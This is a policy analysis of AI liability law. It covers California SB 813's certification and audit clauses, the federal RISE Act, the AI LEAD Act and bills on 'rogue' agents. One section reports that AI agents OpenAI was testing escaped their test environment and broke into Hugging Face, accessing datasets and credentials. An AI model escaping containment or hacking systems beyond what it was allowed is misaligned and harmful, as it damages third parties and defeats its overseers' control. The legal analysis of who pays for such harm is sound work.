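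The bill then stalled in the appropriations committee. McNerney revived it on January 5, 2026, with a new text that removed the presumption. The successive texts that CalMatters reproduces show the clause struck out in that version, and BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* (2026), which summarises it, lists no protection from lawsuits. Legislative analyses from as late as August 2026 still mention the presumption in their cost estimates, but they repeat a passage written in May 2025. Under the January text, ordinary negligence law would again have governed the family's claims against both businesses.

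The last change came in July 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists an amendment about lawsuits over harm from AI, and a slightly reworded version became section 8898.4(b) of the law. An audit of the defendant's system that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer and the fleet company could therefore both show the jury a favourable audit, but it would help the fleet company little because the company had seen the problems itself. Its value to the developer would depend on whether the auditor had tested the function that failed. The family could also use an audit that contained warnings the developer ignored. Courts already treat compliance with industry standards in much the same way, so the clause mostly restates existing law.

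### The quarrel over the shield

The Judiciary Committee's main objection to the March version was that certified developers would have little reason to do more than the certificate required. It argued that SB 813 would set a ceiling on safety precautions, whereas SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a minimum for the most powerful models. Shavell's account predicts the same result once companies no longer fear being sued.

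The bill partly addressed this by requiring certifiers to look for heightened care, which sounds like more than negligence law demands, and to withdraw certificates from systems that stopped meeting their requirements. If certifiers did this well, a developer might be more careful with the protection than without it. This reasoning doesn't apply to the fleet company, because nobody would have certified its conduct. The company would even have had a reason not to investigate the software, so that no one could later prove what it knew. Limiting the protection to developers was clearly right.

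The committee also feared that certifiers would compete for developers' business by being lenient. Supporters predicted a "race to the top" in which developers would seek respected certificates to win their customers' trust. But the first draft gave the state few ways to stop a lax certifier. The attorney general had to approve at least one organisation, could not modify its plan, and would rely on it to audit its own independence every year. The May version added conflict-of-interest rules. Even Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, which favoured the voluntary approach, urged caution about who would do the certifying.

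Both predictions about competition could come true. A strict certificate might impress customers more than a lax one, but under the March version both would have protected developers equally well in court, so a developer worried mainly about lawsuits would have chosen the easier one. Under the final law a jury can discount a lax audit, which gives developers some reason to choose a demanding auditor. This is an advantage of weakening the legal effect of certification.

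SB 813 could also have left people harmed by certified AI without compensation. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. If the drone's software were certified, the victims' families could not recover damages from its developer. Supporters could argue that more inspections might reduce the number of victims, but nobody had evidence of how large the effect would be. The bill also offered the remaining victims no substitute for a lawsuit. It lacked the compulsory insurance and shared fund that accompany the nuclear industry's liability cap under the Price-Anderson Act.

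Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the shield was unnecessary because courts could already consider whether a company had followed a certifier's standards. If the standards were good, the company would have a strong argument that it had been careful, and if they were poor, a jury could find them inadequate. The best reply is that a developer that pays for a certificate and changes its product to get it would like to know what the certificate is worth before a jury decides, and the uncertainty is a real disadvantage. But the March version would have provided that certainty by ensuring that the family lost, even if both defendants had been careless. The final clause is close to the existing law as the trial lawyers described it.

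Much of the industry, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, also opposed the bill, even when it offered near-total immunity. Both groups objected that industry would have too little say in the certifying bodies, and the Chamber complained about vague terms such as "heightened care". By January 2026, the bill no longer offered immunity, and TechNet was objecting that it "lacks clear incentives".

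### What the law does now

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and creates a framework that Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes as voluntary. The certifiers are now called independent verification organizations, and the Government Operations Agency, not the attorney general, approves them. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish its application requirements, approval criteria and procedures for suspending or removing a verifier. It must also convene working groups, which will include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards.

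SB 813 lets a verifier accept payment from the company it assesses, but only at market rates and never on terms that depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Each verifier must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding. Developers do not have to hire a verifier before releasing a model, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

The clause about audits refers to standards "identified" under the law, but the law does not clearly specify how the agency is to identify them. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed the bill to the end, warned that such standards could lead juries to expect developers to get audits, even though the audits are voluntary. That seems plausible, because if most frontier developers come to hire verifiers, a developer that refuses will look careless.

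It is also unclear which inspections count as audits. Anthropic, which supported the final bill, distinguished audits of a company's internal controls from verifiers' technical assessments of models. The law defines a "covered AI audit" as an examination of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A court might therefore have to decide whether the clause covers a verifier's test of the model itself. The answer may not matter much, since a judge could admit the test as ordinary evidence of care.

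Without the liability shield, developers have less reason to volunteer for inspection. One solution is to make inspection compulsory, which the coalition that raised the drone example preferred. In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would have required such developers to hire federally licensed verifiers. A legislature that can require inspections doesn't need to offer immunity in exchange for them, but the offer made more sense in early 2025, when California had just failed to enact SB 1047 and a voluntary scheme may have looked like the most that could pass.

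### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would offer a safe harbor without requiring certification. It concerns AI products that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in serving clients. A developer would be immune from civil suits over a product's errors if it had published certain information about the model's design and testing and had told professionals about the product's known limitations. A developer that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct would lose the immunity.

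The bill would not affect the pedestrian's family, since running a fleet of cars is not a professional service to a client. A patient injured by a doctor's reliance on a faulty diagnostic system could not sue a developer that had met the conditions, but could still sue the doctor for malpractice. This is better for victims than the first version of SB 813, which could have left them with nobody to sue. But if the doctor was careful and could not have spotted the error, neither the doctor nor the developer would have to pay. The developer would have met its obligations by describing the fault accurately, even though it is best placed to fix the fault, which could affect thousands of patients.

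## Federal bills that would let people sue AI companies

Several federal bills would make it easier to sue AI companies, the opposite of what the RISE Act would do. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has sponsored most of them, usually with a Democrat. None has become law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated in August, showed only one AI bill as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

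### What Hawley and Blumenthal proposed

In September 2023, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, published a one-page framework for AI legislation. It proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. Both that body and private citizens could sue a company if its model breached people's privacy, violated their civil rights or caused other harm that courts recognise. A statutory right for private citizens to sue over a violation is called a private right of action. The framework was a plan rather than a bill, so it didn't specify what a plaintiff would have to prove.

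Their No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, introduced in June 2023, was much narrower. Section 230 is a 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. If someone is libeled in a Facebook post, they can sue the person who wrote it but not Facebook. A chatbot's maker probably can't use this protection, because it covers only information that somebody else provided, and a chatbot composes its own replies. The bill would have removed the doubt by denying the immunity in any civil claim or prosecution involving generative AI.

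*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, said the bill would empower people harmed by generative AI to sue. But the bill would have removed an immunity without creating a new claim. Someone defamed by a chatbot would still have had to prove defamation, and an injured person would still have had to prove negligence or some other tort. The bill lapsed in January 2025. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would do both. It would end Section 230 altogether, as PYMNTS reported, and give AI developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

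Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act of July 2025 would create a federal tort that lets people sue a company for using or selling their personal data or copyrighted work without their clear consent (Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025)). A novelist, for example, could sue a developer for training a model on her books. The tort would not cover accidents, so it would not help the hospital in the worm case. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and wtfvote.us' *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* records no vote on it.

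### Is a chatbot a product?

The obvious model for physical injuries is products liability, which can make even a careful manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect. But courts have often treated software as a service and declined to treat words and ideas as products.

In May 2025 the judge in Garcia v. Character Technologies allowed a products liability claim to go ahead. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots, killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as an alleged failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The company's main defence was the First Amendment, so a bill about Section 230 would have done little to help Garcia.

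UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the ruling as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. That is fair, but one trial judge made the ruling early in the case, and it doesn't bind other courts. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

Character.AI announced new safety features the week Garcia sued. While the suit was pending, it also built a separate model for teenagers, added parental controls, and in November 2025 stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Given the timing, the lawsuit was probably a major reason for the first changes. The ban is harder to attribute to it, because by then other families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened an inquiry, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. Hawley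 and Blumenthal had also introduced a bill to keep such chatbots away from minors the day before the company announced the ban. Garcia's suit helped create some of this pressure, but nobody can say what the company would have done if it had faced only her claim for damages.

### The AI LEAD Act

Garcia was one of three parents who testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025. At the hearing, Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, previewed a bill to settle the question by statute. He and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29. Hawley compared AI to a toy car, saying parents can sue the manufacturer if the car breaks and injures a child (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*).

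Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, AI systems would be products, and a plaintiff could win against a developer by proving that any of these caused the harm:

- The developer was careless in designing the system, which includes choosing its training data and testing it.
- The developer was careless about instructions or warnings.
- The system didn't live up to an express promise about it.
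- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used it, or misused it, in a foreseeable way. The developer would be strictly liable for this.

The strict liability may be less strict than it sounds. To prove a defective design, a plaintiff would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The drafting is unclear about whether this requirement applies only to claims of careless design or also to strict liability claims. If it applies to both, the jury in a strict liability case would have to decide whether the developer should have built something else, which is close to deciding whether it was careful. Plaintiffs would also face the problem Weil identified, that nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

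The bill would make proof easier in other ways. A plaintiff wouldn't need to propose an alternative design if the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable". A jury could also infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, much as Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would let it infer carelessness. A product that failed to comply with a safety law would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses, but compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favour. This treatment of compliance is far less favourable to developers than that in the first version of SB 813.

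The largest change may be the definition of harm, which includes financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. If the worm emptied someone's bank account, they would have a claim, which they usually wouldn't have under negligence law.

Businesses that use somebody else's AI, which the bill calls deployers, would usually not be liable. A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system, or if it deliberately misused the system and this caused the harm. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request, as long as the developer was in court and could pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, victims could hold the deployer liable instead, and the deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer. This would give businesses a reason to buy AI from companies that can pay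 their debts.

In the self-driving example used to test SB 813, the pedestrian's family could sue the software developer under the AI LEAD Act. The fleet company could probably get itself dismissed from that case, even though it knew about the faults, because it had used the software as the developer intended. The family would then have to sue the company under state negligence law. The bill would allow this because it would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could give people stronger protection.

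Developers and deployers couldn't use their terms of service to make people waive their rights, keep them out of a particular court or unreasonably limit liability. Developers couldn't impose such terms on deployers either. The ban appears to cover clauses that force customers into private arbitration. Congress is better placed than the states to ban these clauses because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state laws that single them out. The similar ban in the Future of Life Institute's model state bill could therefore be overridden.

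Under the AI LEAD Act, the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue in federal court, generally within four years of discovering the harm and its cause. For a child, the four years would start when the child turns 18. The act would also cover harm that occurred before its enactment, if the suit was filed afterwards (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*).

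The bill's list of who may sue does not include companies, although the section on developers' liability is titled "harm to business or consumer". If courts took the list literally, a company that owned the hospital in the worm case would have no claim of its own. This looks like a drafting mistake, and the sponsors could easily fix it. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee on the day they introduced it (U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025)).

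### What could Hugging Face claim?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets (Virtualization Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026)).

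If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for the cost of investigating and repairing the breach, its negligence claim would be stronger than the hospital's in some ways. OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents were its own, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so nobody would have to work out whose model was responsible. There was also no criminal user, so OpenAI couldn't compare itself to a gun manufacturer. The claim's weak point would be the damage, because copying a file breaks nothing and most courts would call the cost of responding pure economic loss.

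The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, covers this kind of loss much better, because it already lets victims sue for the cost of responding to an attack. But they have to prove that the defendant violated the act, which for break-ins generally means intentional or knowing access without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The CFAA also expressly bars private suits over negligent software design, which is close to what Hugging Face would allege.

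Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, illustrated the gap at a Senate hearing on September 30. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident would make them read like a criminal indictment containing a confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Employers are generally liable for torts their employees commit in the course of their work, but an AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't commit a tort for which its developer would be liable.

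Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks companies can no longer plead ignorance after several such attacks. That argument is good for negligence but weaker for the CFAA, because knowing that your agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing that they are breaking into a particular one. Leonard Bailey, who formerly ran a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he wouldn't look to the current CFAA for charges.

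It is unclear whether the AI LEAD Act would help Hugging Face sue OpenAI. The Act covers financial loss, but Hugging Face may have trouble using it because it is a company. Strict liability under the Act also depends on whether a product was defective when the developer sold or distributed it, and OpenAI was still testing the agents.

### Two proposals on rogue agents

The day after the hearing, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill's terms. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Federal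 and state attorneys general could bring cases.

OpenAI knew that its agents might be able to hack, because it was running a cybersecurity evaluation. A case under the bill would therefore depend on whether its precautions were reasonable. That is a negligence test, although Hawley had earlier described his plan as making companies liable for reckless design (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). Courts commonly make companies pay damages for negligence but rarely send people to prison for it, and Murphy wants executives to face possible prison time. The civil half of the bill would be useful even without the criminal half.

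Hugging Face's own ability to sue would depend on how the bill changed the CFAA's existing right to sue. If the bill kept the exclusion for negligent software design, OpenAI would certainly rely on it. According to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm suggested giving victims an explicit right to sue AI developers and deployers over agents' cyberattacks. That would be the safest way to draft the bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote that they planned to.

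On October 7, Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Under strict liability like this, Hugging Face wouldn't have to argue about OpenAI's precautions, provided the law covered purely financial loss. Ohm's proposal wouldn't help Hugging Face because it limits strict liability to serious physical injuries and deaths.

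### The White House prefers lawsuits

The Trump administration also wants AI companies to fear being sued, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On October 9, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but it didn't specify the consequences for failing to do so.

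Legal experts doubt that existing law is good enough. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that nobody yet knows whether the law requires developers to make their models secure, or whether users share the blame for what they tell a model to do. Weil worries that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law would hold nobody responsible (Stanciuc). Ohm was more hopeful. He told senators that the common law was flexible enough to apply old principles of liability to new situations. His optimism is harder to share in a case like Hugging Face's, where the damage is financial and nobody intended it, than in one where an agent physically injures someone.

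If the administration wants to use lawsuits in place of regulation, it has a strong reason to support bills that fill this gap. However, Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the administration's support for the AI LEAD Act as uncertain, given its policy of minimising burdens on AI developers.

### Objections from the industry and its allies

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. Republican senators at the September hearing worried about falling behind China. The AI LEAD Act would partly address that concern because it also covers foreign developers, who would have to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits before offering their systems in the United States. Even with an agent, though, a company in China might not pay a judgment.

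A better objection is that the AI LEAD Act covers too much. Its definition of an AI system includes software that uses any "algorithmic or computational methods" to help make decisions, which seems to cover an ordinary route planner. Limiting the Act to machine learning would solve much of this problem without weakening the bill against the companies its sponsors have in mind.

Developers also object to paying for harm that other people cause with their tools. A light-touch federal framework that The Fulcrum summarised in 2026 would not hold developers responsible for misuse by third parties, and warns that open-ended liability could produce excessive lawsuits. The counterargument is that developers decide which safeguards a model has, and often nobody else can be found to pay. The AI LEAD Act would make developers strictly liable only for defects that are dangerous in foreseeable use or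 misuse, which excludes bizarre misuse of a sound product. One developer, Bria AI, which makes image-generation models, endorsed the bill.

Liability is hardest on developers that publish their models' weights, because they can't monitor the copies or take them back. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they said strengthen defences and increase transparency (葉). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that open models help defenders more than attackers. For a small developer, heavy liability could have much the same effect as a ban.

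The AI LEAD Act would excuse a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification, but only if the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. People routinely strip the safeguards from open models, so a developer would struggle to argue that it hadn't anticipated this. An American business using a free Chinese model could also be liable in the developer's place if the court couldn't reach the developer. Both rules would encourage caution about releasing and adopting open models, but they would also discourage some harmless uses. A clearer list of the precautions expected before release would help, since developers can do very little once the weights are public.
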